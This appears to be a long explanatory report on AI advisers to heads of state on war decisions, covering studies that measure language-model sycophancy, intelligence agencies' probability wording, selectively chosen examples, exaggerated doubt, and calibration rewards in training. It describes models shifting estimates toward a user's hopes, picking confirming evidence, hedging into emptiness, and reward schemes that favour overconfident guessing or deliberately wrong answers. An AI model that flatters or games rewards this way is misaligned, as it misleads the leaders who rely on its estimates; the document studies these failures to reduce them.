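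*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an opinion shifts a language model's probability estimate by asking each question in three versions. The first gave only the evidence. The second added that a person with a randomly chosen name believed a certain outcome would happen. The third attributed that belief to the user, with the words "I believe". The version with a stranger serves as a comparison because anyone's opinion may be a little evidence. If the model's estimate shifts further when the user holds the opinion than when a stranger does, the extra shift looks like sycophancy.

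Atwell and colleagues measured each shift in log-odds. The user's extra effect is the log-odds when the opinion is the user's minus the log-odds when it is a stranger's. If an adviser's own estimate was 40% but it told an eager president 70%, the shift would be 1.25. The table shows the measured shifts and how the total shift would change an estimate of 40%.

| Model | Stranger's opinion instead of none | User's opinion instead of a stranger's | User's opinion instead of none | 40% becomes |
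|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 44% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 54% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 68% |

Every model shifted toward the user's opinion, but not all for the same reason. GPT-4o mini shifted four-fifths as far when a stranger held the opinion, so it seems to have been responding to opinions in general. Both Llama models hardly shifted unless the opinion was the user's.

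In a small extra test on the larger Llama model, changing the user's "I believe" to "I'm pretty sure" roughly doubled the total shift, from 0.55 to 1.11, which would turn 40% into 67% instead of 54%. The shift also depended on how researchers obtained the probability. When they asked each question five times with some randomness, the shift fell to 0.17 for Mistral but rose to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini.

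Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. They asked each model for the chance of the outcome before seeing the evidence, and for how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were going to happen and if it were not. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that is consistent with those answers. Suppose a model starts at 40% and rates the evidence as three times as likely if the neighbor is going to give in. It should then arrive at 67%. If it answers only 55%, and the president's enthusiasm pushes it to 65%, its error shrinks. In their data, sycophancy usually reduced the error of models that had reacted too little to the evidence, and increased the error of those that had reacted too much. A staff that checked only accuracy could therefore mistake sycophancy for good judgment. In this example, a president who hoped for the opposite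 outcome would push the estimate further from 67%.

The design behind these results is more useful than the numbers, which are a poor guide to how much a current adviser would bend. Most of the models were small or old, and the questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and what different cultures consider acceptable.

### From a leader's tone to a memo

People rarely ask for advice in percentages, and chatbots rarely answer in them. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of a boss who is sure that a deal will close and an employee who is nearly certain it won't. The employee tells the boss that things might not work out "but there is still hope", moving partway toward the boss's view without agreeing with it.

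To measure such movement, Botas and colleagues had AI models write 32 prompts about each of 349 claims, with the imagined user sounding anything from skeptical to convinced. They gave the prompts to 18 models. Other AI models then judged how strongly each prompt and each answer supported the claim, by estimating what someone who meant those words would pay for a bet that returned $1 if the claim were true. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

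log-odds of the answer = α + β × log-odds of the prompt

The constant α measures how believable the claim is to the model, and β measures how much the user's attitude changes the answer. The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the user's attitude makes no difference to the answer, and a score of 100 means the answer would shift as much as the user's attitude does.

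The scores below are from August 2026, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The percentages illustrate what the average scores would mean for a forecast. In the example, the model estimates a 40% chance that the neighbor will give in when the user is neutral, and the user then sounds 90% sure of it.

| Model | Score in conversation | 40% becomes | Score when given a task | 40% becomes |
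|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 55% | 70 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 16 | 49% | 65 | 74% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 48% | 34 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 44% | 18 | 50% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 43% | 17 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 41% | 19 | 50% |

The task results in the right half of the table should worry a president's staff more, because staff assign a lot of tasks. A staffer who writes "Draft a memo on how the strikes will make them give in," instead of asking whether they will, takes the answer for granted. All 18 models went along with such assumptions more in tasks than in conversation. Claude Fable 5 showed essentially no pandering in conversation but a clear amount when given a task.

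It is often fine for a model to go along with a task without arguing, as when a student needs talking points for a debate, so Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the truth clearly mattered, such as a doctor's request for a report to justify sending a patient home. A model can do such a task and still correct its premise. When a user asked for a health sign containing an exaggerated figure, Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected figure.

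The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact scores. The ranking barely changed when the researchers used different judges, but one judge, used alone, gave task scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other's. The researchers tested only single exchanges in English, and a leader who keeps pushing might shift a model's answers more. A low score can also be a bad sign, because a model that never changes its answer for anyone would score 0.

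### Trusting a better source than the user

The October 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues suggests that sycophancy comes only partly from models having learned to seek the user's approval, which is the usual explanation. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim in favor of a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

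An unsupported claim swayed the models more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which matches the overall pattern in BASIL. But experts, reference works and lookup tools swayed them far more than the user did. The models followed a source more often when the researchers said it had a more accurate track record. When the user backed one wrong answer and a reliable source backed a different wrong answer, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

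A useful model has to change its answers when it reads something new, and part of what looks like flattery may be the model relying too heavily on a user's bare assertion. In an experiment on open models, Shapira and colleagues disabled a tiny set of internal weights that supported sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic but also worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

They also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. This made little difference, which suggests that the models were not agreeing just to please whoever was watching. But approval could still be the original cause, because a model that learned in training to agree with users could keep doing so even when no user will see the answer.

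The comparison between two Claude models shows why less sycophancy isn't always better. In this test, half of the claims were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | 6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | 20 points |

Sonnet 5 changes its estimates under pressure from almost anyone. Opus 5 resists pressure from the user, but it resists the expert nearly as much, even when the expert is right. A president needs an adviser that rarely gives way to the user but usually gives way to an expert who is right, and neither model comes close.

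### Secrets and hopes

An adviser should not ignore the leader, who often knows things the adviser does not. It should adjust its estimate for the leader's secret information but not for the leader's hope. As with any other evidence, a leader's claim that a neighboring state will give in should raise the estimate only if the adviser would be more likely to hear that claim when the state was about to give in.

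Suppose the adviser estimates a 40% chance that the neighbor will give in, or odds of 2 to 3. The president then reveals that spies have recorded the neighbor's finance minister telling the cabinet that the money will run out by winter. If the adviser would be three times as likely to hear this about a government that was going to give in as about one that was not, the odds rise to 2 to 1, and the estimate should go up to 67%.

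Now suppose the president says only, "I'm certain they'll fold." If this president says so before every crisis, the remark is equally likely whether or not the other side will fold, so the estimate should stay at 40%. But the president's certainty may come from a briefing the adviser hasn't seen, which could be a reason to change the estimate. The adviser should therefore ask what the certainty is based on, and stay at 40% until it gets an answer.

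This makes sycophancy harder to measure in a president's office than in a laboratory. BASIL compares the user with a stranger, but a president has intelligence that a stranger lacks, so giving the president's view somewhat more weight could be reasonable. The Pander Score avoids this problem by using claims on which users are unlikely to have new information and by discarding prompts that contain evidence. It therefore measures how models respond to a user's hopes, but not whether they would make good use of secret information.

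Real secrets can also mislead if someone has picked which ones to share. Netanyahu's presentation on February 11 was full of intelligence, and Caine told Trump the next day that the Israelis routinely "oversell" because they need American help. An adviser that received only that presentation would have had plenty of secret information, all chosen to support one conclusion. If an eager leader or ally would find encouraging news to pass on whether or not the neighbor was about to give in, hearing such news should hardly change the adviser's estimate. The adviser should ask what the other reports contain.

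A leader's stated intention, such as "I will keep up the blockade for a year if I have to," is a reason to change the forecast if the adviser believes it, because the blockade affects what the neighbor will do. The leader's values belong in the final decision, since only the leader can say how many lives a port is worth, but they don't affect whether the neighbor will give in.

### Yes-men in the command post

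Armed forces have begun to build their own chatbots, including DefGPT for the Dutch army. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) examines how sycophancy would affect such systems. In one of its examples, described in Asser Institute's *[New publication] “Digital yes-men* (2025), an officer hears that a target is clear of civilians, although a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing.

Kwik expects a sycophantic system to strengthen its users' existing biases in the short term and, over a longer period, to make the organization trust it too much. His reasoning is theoretical and mainly concerns targeting and other planning tasks, but it probably applies at least as strongly to advice about whether to fight. A president could rely on an agreeable adviser through several small successes, as in Axelrod and Page's model, before a war goes wrong.

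Kwik thinks developers can reduce sycophancy through training but never eliminate it at the design stage, so armed forces should also train the people who use these systems. Officers could learn to avoid wording known to trigger agreement, and commands could adopt procedures to limit the damage when a model's output is still sycophantic. The tests support his advice about wording, since a change as small as "I'm pretty sure" greatly shifted one model's estimates.

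Neutral wording, however, will protect a president less than it protects an officer. A staff member can remove any hint of the president's hopes from the question, but if the president has been giving speeches about the neighboring country for months, an adviser that searches the news will find them.

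## Wording the estimate so that a leader can use it

An adviser can resist a president's hopes and still mislead them with vague wording. In early 1961 the CIA was preparing to land about a thousand Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, and President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, to assess the plan. They thought it had roughly a 30% chance of success, according to *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019), but in writing they gave it "a fair chance of ultimate success".

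### A fair chance

Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, meant the phrase as a warning, like a C on a school test. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara understood it that way, but General David Shoup, who commanded the Marine Corps, thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefing papers, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan. After the Bay of Pigs landing failed in April, he wondered why nobody had warned him.

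People still read "fair chance" optimistically. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a Good Judgment workshop where participants translated the phrase into numbers from 15% to 75%. The median was 60%, twice what the Chiefs had meant.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's memorandum had other problems besides the phrase "a fair chance". The Chiefs wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, called the plans for supplying the force "marginal at best", and listed popular support among the unknowns. But they gave no probability for an uprising, and "a fair chance" was much easier to repeat than the conditions attached to it. They were also judging an earlier plan to land near the town of Trinidad, so their estimate didn't cover the landing that took place.

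A numerical estimate might not have stopped the invasion either. McNamara later said he had known the Chiefs thought the plan was unlikely to work, but had believed the United States would not get a better chance to overthrow Castro.

American analysts had known about the problem for ten years. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that in March 1951 he and his colleagues on the CIA's Board of National Estimates called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, because his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

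Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave each phrase a number. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and so on down to "almost certainly not" at 7%. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned "serious possibility" altogether. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. He suspected that analysts also liked vague phrases as a way to avoid responsibility. He eventually gave up on getting the agencies to adopt a strict vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

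### Seven terms for probability

American and British intelligence agencies now have official charts much like Kent's. The American chart appears in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203 that sets rules for all the American intelligence agencies. The British chart, called the "probability yardstick", appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

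| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
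| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The same estimate can sound quite different in Washington and London. An American analyst would call a 42% chance of victory "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban. The British scale has no term for exactly 50%.

The wide American ranges can also hide how much an attack would improve the odds of success. If air strikes raised a neighboring government's chance of giving in from 22% to 42%, they would nearly double it, but an adviser would call the outcome "unlikely" with or without them. Similarly, "almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%. For a war that would kill two million people, 1% means 20,000 expected deaths and 5% means 100,000.

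A scale also helps only readers who know it. A president who has never seen the table will interpret "unlikely" in his own way, and a general-purpose language model may not follow either scale unless the staff tell it to. When Claude called one Iranian scenario "speculative" in its memo, de Waal had to guess what that meant. Language models may also disagree with each other about such words, as the AI judges in the Pander Score study did. Staff can check whether an adviser uses its phrases consistently by asking it to put a number on each one, then giving it the numbers in a new conversation and asking for the phrases.

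### Likelihood and confidence

Both governments separate the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in that estimate. Friedman gives the example of a coin toss, where almost anyone would put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. Someone who hasn't followed an election might also give a candidate a 50% chance, but with low confidence, because they have nothing better to go on.

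ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from.

The labels have not worked well in the United States. In a 2019 paper, released in 2024, the National Intelligence University reported that agencies defined the levels differently, that senior readers were confused, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. It also argued that likelihood and confidence are hard to separate. An analyst can sensibly have moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but not low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade, since weak evidence can't justify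 near certainty.

That argument is right about the invasion but doesn't hold for every extreme estimate. An analyst who knows almost nothing about Sylvania can still say that it will almost certainly *not* invade tomorrow, because the base rate of invasions on any given day is very low.

An AI adviser should replace a label such as "low confidence" with a sentence or two of explanation. The label might mean that the evidence is poor, that reasonable experts disagree, or that next week's news could change the estimate. A president would respond differently to each, and only the last is clearly a reason to consider waiting.

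### What a number adds

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured how much information forecasts lose when words replace numbers. The study took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers for the Good Judgment Project, rounded each to the middle of the range that a verbal term would cover, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters, average | Superforecasters, median question |
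|---|---|---|---|
| Seven terms with the current American ranges | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven terms with equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two categories, as with "we assess" | 31.4% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The best forecasters lose the most accuracy when their forecasts are rounded into broad categories, because they often give very low or very high probabilities and are usually right. Suppose a superforecaster gives a coup a 2% chance and it doesn't happen. The squared error is 0.0004. With only three equal categories, the forecast is rounded to 17%, the midpoint of the lowest category, and the error rises to 0.028, about 70 times as much. An AI adviser as accurate as a superforecaster would presumably lose about as much accuracy.

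Most forecasters would lose almost no accuracy by using the current American terms. But this calculation assumes that readers know the range each term covers and take the middle of it. Kennedy did not read "a fair chance" that way, so the loss is probably larger in practice. Friedman and colleagues also did not randomly assign people to forecast in words or numbers, and the average forecast horizon was only 76 days.

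The UK government prefers words because readers might take a figure such as 55% as more precise than the evidence allows. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence during the hunt for bin Laden, said the percentages debated then were "not particularly meaningful" to him. President Obama later said they had "disguised uncertainty". An adviser can make an estimate seem less precise by rounding it. In the Good Judgment Project, where people could enter any whole percentage, about three-quarters of forecasts were multiples of 5%.

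Numbers seem to affect decisions. In experiments with more than 600 national security professionals, Friedman found that small differences in probability changed their choices, even though many insisted they would not. Stating the probabilities explicitly also made participants more cautious about risking lives and resources. This is some evidence against the fear that a precise figure will embolden a leader, though the decisions were hypothetical.

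According to the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976 but later discontinued the trial. A contributor to The Cipher Brief calls even the scale of seven official terms "restrictive and cumbersome" and argues that the best intelligence often reaches officials in a quick email or phone call. An AI adviser has less reason to leave out a number, since it can add one to a quick answer with almost no effort.

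A number is also harder to soften without anyone noticing. In a 2025 memo, the National Intelligence Council judged it unlikely that Venezuela's government was coordinating with a criminal gang, which contradicted the White House. Just Security reports that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told the council to revise the memo so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. The revised version had softer language but kept the judgment. If the memo had given a 20% chance, the council would have had to leave the figure alone or visibly change it.

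The best wording is usually a plain word followed by a rounded number, as in "unlikely, about 35%". People who skip numbers still get the general idea from the word, and the number limits how loosely anyone can interpret it.

### Examples chosen to please

True evidence can also mislead a leader if the adviser selects it to fit what the leader already thinks. Suppose a president suspects that bombed governments usually give in, and asks an AI for examples. The AI gives three accurate ones. Before asking, the president thought it equally likely that such governments give in 70% of the time or 30% of the time. If the three examples were a random sample, they would be about 13 times as likely if the 70% rate were correct (0.7³ against 0.3³), and the president should become 93% sure of that rate. But an adviser looking for governments that gave in could have found three at either rate, so the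 examples should leave the president at 50%.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyze what happens when such conversations continue. If an AI draws its examples from the way the world really works, a rational user gets closer to the truth with each one. If it draws them as though the user's idea were true, each user becomes more certain of that idea, while the average belief across many users gets no closer to the truth. This happens even when users are neither biased nor vain, as long as they don't know how the AI chose the examples.

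In one experiment, 557 people played a guessing game. They saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated how likely their guess was to be right. An AI, GPT-5.1, then showed them more numbers that fit the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds. The actual rule was that all three numbers had to be even.

| How the AI chose the numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
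|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Someone who guessed that the rule was "numbers that go up by two" might feel surer after a confirming AI showed them 8-10-12, but might have to think again after a contradicting AI showed them 2-8-14. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm guesses. Participants who saw random numbers found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. They also lost confidence, mostly with good reason, since 70% of them were still wrong.

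Unlike a war cabinet's decisions, the game was abstract and had no stakes. Participants who saw random numbers were also the most likely to leave before giving a final rating. But a president's staff can easily act on the result. They should ask for every air campaign since 1945 that aimed to change a government's policy, and how each one ended, instead of asking for cases in which bombing worked.

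Flattery seems to affect how people see themselves too. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic afterward.

Cheng and colleagues found something similar in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Those who got the sycophantic version felt about 25% more "in the right" than the others and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again, although Schwardmann's participants showed no such preference.

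In these experiments, a neutral, machine-like tone did not weaken the effect of sycophantic advice, and neither did telling people that the advice came from an AI. The effect was stronger on people who thought the source was objective. The experiments were about apologies, not military decisions, but a dry memo from an official system could well persuade a president more than open flattery would.

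### Trust and empty caution

*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a British report, found that decision-makers were more willing to trust AI-supported intelligence when non-AI sources they could interpret supported it. This makes sense only if those sources are independent of the AI's evidence, so the adviser should name any evidence they share. The decision-makers' knowledge of AI also varied greatly, so an adviser cannot assume that a leader knows what its percentages are based on.

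An adviser can also hedge so much that it says nothing. Kent admitted that when his colleagues faced a question they couldn't answer, they sometimes listed the "ifs" and hoped the reader would work out the estimate later. He also warned that a reader who sees too many unimportant "possibles" will stop noticing the important ones. Leaders will likewise stop noticing an AI's warnings if it adds "war is unpredictable" to every answer, whether it thinks an attack has a 5% or a 95% chance of success. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments merely to reduce the risk of being wrong.

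Staff can catch this kind of hedging by asking what would have to happen for the answer to be wrong. If they can't think of anything, the adviser hasn't made a forecast.

### Should an adviser exaggerate its doubts?

Some people might want an AI adviser to deliberately overstate its doubts to prevent wars. They would have a reasonable case, because officials tend to be overconfident and a failed war can kill enormous numbers of people. Nobody can undo a failed war, but a leader who wrongly decides against an attack can often reconsider the next month.

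The benefit of understating the chance of success is clearest with a leader who ignores how bad a failure would be. Suppose a successful attack would be worth 1 and a failed one −3. At a 70% chance of success, the attack's expected value is 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2, so the country should not launch it. But a president who attacks whenever the chance is above 50% will launch it unless the adviser gives a lower number, such as 45%.

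Deliberate caution might also help if both sides used it. In Fearon's account, governments can fail to find a deal when each overestimates its chances of winning. If cautious advisers lowered both estimates, more deals would become acceptable to both.

Even so, the cost of a disaster belongs in the decision and not in the probability. If *G* is the gain from success and *L* the loss from failure, an attack is worth more than doing nothing only if

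*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

With a gain of 1 from success and a loss of 3 from failure, a plan is worth taking only if the chance of success *p* is above 75%. The threshold is this high because failure would be so bad. A careful president who hears an honest estimate of 70% will therefore refuse without the adviser exaggerating the risk. If the honest estimate is 80% and the adviser lowers it to 65% because failure would be so bad, the president counts that harm twice and rejects a plan worth taking, perhaps one to stop a massacre or defend an ally.

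Exaggerated doubt can make an attack more likely. Doubt normally moves an estimate toward 50%, so an adviser that applied it to a plan with a 10% chance of success might report 30%. To discourage every attack, the adviser would have to be especially pessimistic about force, which is a policy preference rather than humility. If it doubted everything equally, it would also understate the chance that sanctions or talks will work, which could lead a president to choose force instead.

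The exaggeration will not stay secret for long. A president who notices that plans rated at 45% succeed 70% of the time will start adding 25 points to the adviser's estimates, and will later read an honest 45% as 70%. A rival may notice as well. If only one government has a pessimistic adviser, that government will concede more than it needs to, and the rival will learn to demand more.

None of this rules out caution that makes the estimate more accurate. If an adviser's 90% forecasts have come true only 60% of the time, its staff should correct them. When the chance of failure is 30%, the adviser can also tell a president who ignores costs exactly what failure would involve. And a president can decide in advance to attack only if the chance of success is above 75%, so that the cabinet can see the caution and argue about it.

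### Three answers to one president

Suppose the president from the earlier example writes to an AI adviser that the strikes will make the neighbor accept his terms, and asks for a page to read to the cabinet. The best available estimate is a 34% chance of acceptance within six months if he attacks and 20% if he doesn't. All the facts and numbers here are invented. A flattering adviser might answer:

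> The neighboring government is at its weakest in a decade. Its cabinet is divided, its generals are unhappy and its money is running out. The strikes would probably disable most of its missile sites, and several governments in similar positions accepted terms soon after an air campaign began. Acting now offers a strong prospect of success.

Every fact in this answer could be true, but the adviser has answered an easier question about missile sites instead of the one about the president's terms. It also mentions the three past campaigns that worked and leaves out the seven that did not. Its phrase "a strong prospect" is as vague as "fair chance".

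An evasive adviser might answer:

> Military operations are unpredictable. The government could accept the terms or resist, and escalation is a serious possibility. Much will depend on how its generals and outside powers respond. The president should weigh the potential benefits against the risks.

No outcome could prove this answer wrong. The president can take it as permission, since it gives no reason to think the strikes will fail.

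A good adviser might answer:

> The strikes probably won't make them accept your terms. I put the chance of acceptance within six months at about 34% if you attack and 20% if you don't. If you attack, the result depends mainly on whether their generals desert, and I think there is a 20% chance that they will. If they do, the chance of acceptance is about 90%. If they stay loyal, it is about 20%, the same as without an attack. In the worst plausible case, a third country joins the war and more than 50,000 people die. I put the chance of that at about 5% if you attack and under 1% if you don't. If commanders start refusing orders, my estimate of the chance of acceptance will rise well above 50%. If the government pays them and they move troops to the border, it will fall close to 20%. Your agencies expect to know more in two weeks, though by then the neighbor may have hidden some of its missiles.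 I don't know whether the generals have decided anything, and I haven't seen your secret reports. In 3 of 20 past crises, the outcome was one that nobody had listed, so I suggest keeping some forces in reserve. Whether 14 more percentage points are worth these risks is your decision.

Much of this follows existing rules for human analysts. ODNI asks them to state the main message first, explain what follows if a key assumption is wrong, and cover unlikely outcomes with serious consequences. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, they should also identify signs and opportunities to gather information that would make them more or less certain. Giving the estimate both with and without an attack is less standard, but the president might credit the strikes with the whole 34% if he saw only the first figure.

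The good answer is the longest, so an aide will probably shorten it before the cabinet meets. The adviser should therefore supply a one-sentence version that includes both figures and the main assumption: "Attacking would only raise the chance that they accept our terms from about 20% to 34%, and would probably fail unless their generals desert."

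## Training a model to report doubt and resist pressure

A president's staff can instruct an AI adviser to answer like the good adviser above. A developer can go further by rewarding such answers during training. The officials Friedman studied became more cautious after two minutes of reading about overconfidence, while a model can practice on tens of thousands of graded questions. The model's habits will depend on exactly what the developer rewards, and habits learned on trivia questions may not carry over to advice about war.

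### What the developers want

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long description of how their models should behave. Anthropic trains Claude using its description, which it calls a constitution. In a passage quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*, Anthropic asks for "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". According to a guide to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic also wants Claude to help out of care for people rather than a desire to please, and to avoid epistemic cowardice, which means giving vague answers to stay out of trouble, as the evasive adviser did.

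A government can't assume that every version of Claude fits this description. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* for its mainline, general-access models, and acknowledges in the introduction that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behavior may fall short of it. A defense ministry that buys a specialized model should ask which parts of the constitution still apply.

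OpenAI sets similar goals in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). It wants a model's factual answers to stay the same however the user phrases the question. If users state their own view, the model may ask why they hold it, but should not change its answer just to agree. OpenAI also wants models to mention uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit about it when the stakes are high.

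Some of OpenAI's defaults are poorly suited to a war adviser. By default, OpenAI's models should express doubt in phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them, so the staff has to ask. Users can also override the rule against sycophancy with an explicit instruction, so in principle a president could order the model to be encouraging.

OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and does not claim that its models already meet it. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on its own measure of compliance, which covers honesty and other matters, such as avoiding content that breaks its rules. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was sycophantic even though the Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should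 handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A staffer supplies such a premise by asking for a memo on how the strikes will make the neighbor give in.

### Why guessing pays

Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model sees a 40% chance that the neighbor will accept the president's terms. Answering "no" earns 0.6 on average, "yes" earns 0.4, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model should always answer. The reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so training does nothing to keep that confidence from rising toward certainty.

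A proper scoring rule corrects this. If a model believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*, its Brier loss is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. The expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The report *q* appears only in the last term, which is never negative and equals zero when *q* = *p*. The model's average loss is therefore lowest when it reports its actual estimate. If that estimate is 40%, the average loss is 0.24 for a report of 40%, 0.33 for 70% and 0.40 for 0%.

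### Paying for both accuracy and honesty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two kinds of reward. Their model answers a question and then states its confidence *q* that the answer is right. If *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*a* − (*q* − *a*)²

| Answer | Stated confidence | Usual reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
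| Right and confident | 95% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right but hedged | 60% | 1 | 0.84 |
| No answer | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong but hedged | 60% | 0 | −0.36 |
| Wrong and confident | 95% | 0 | −0.90 |

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks these five outcomes in the same order. The usual reward can't produce that ranking, because it gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer.

Damani and colleagues proved that a model can't increase its expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, even though that confidence would be perfectly accurate. If the model's stated confidence matches *p*, the chance that its answer is right, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². The expected reward is therefore 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, 0.16 for one with a 40% chance, and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

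This result depends on the scoring rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score works because its penalty can never exceed 1. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no upper limit. Under it, a model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and honestly reported 50% confidence, would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. The model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report 0% confidence, for a reward of zero.

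### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question and sometimes left out one or both of the relevant ones, so the model had to notice when it lacked evidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

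| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers only, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy on similar questions by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model rewarded only for right answers was wrong 37% of the time, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, the same scores it would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer.

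Discrimination improved less. After training with the combined reward, a right answer had a 69% chance of getting higher confidence than a wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that gave 62% confidence every time would have scored about 0.235, so much of what this model learned was how often it is right overall. That is useful to a president, who also needs to know which estimates to doubt.

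For comparison, Damani and colleagues also measured confidence using the token probabilities of the model rewarded only for right answers. These probabilities separated right from wrong answers slightly better (72%) than the combined-reward model's stated confidence, but they were badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.36. The model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning.

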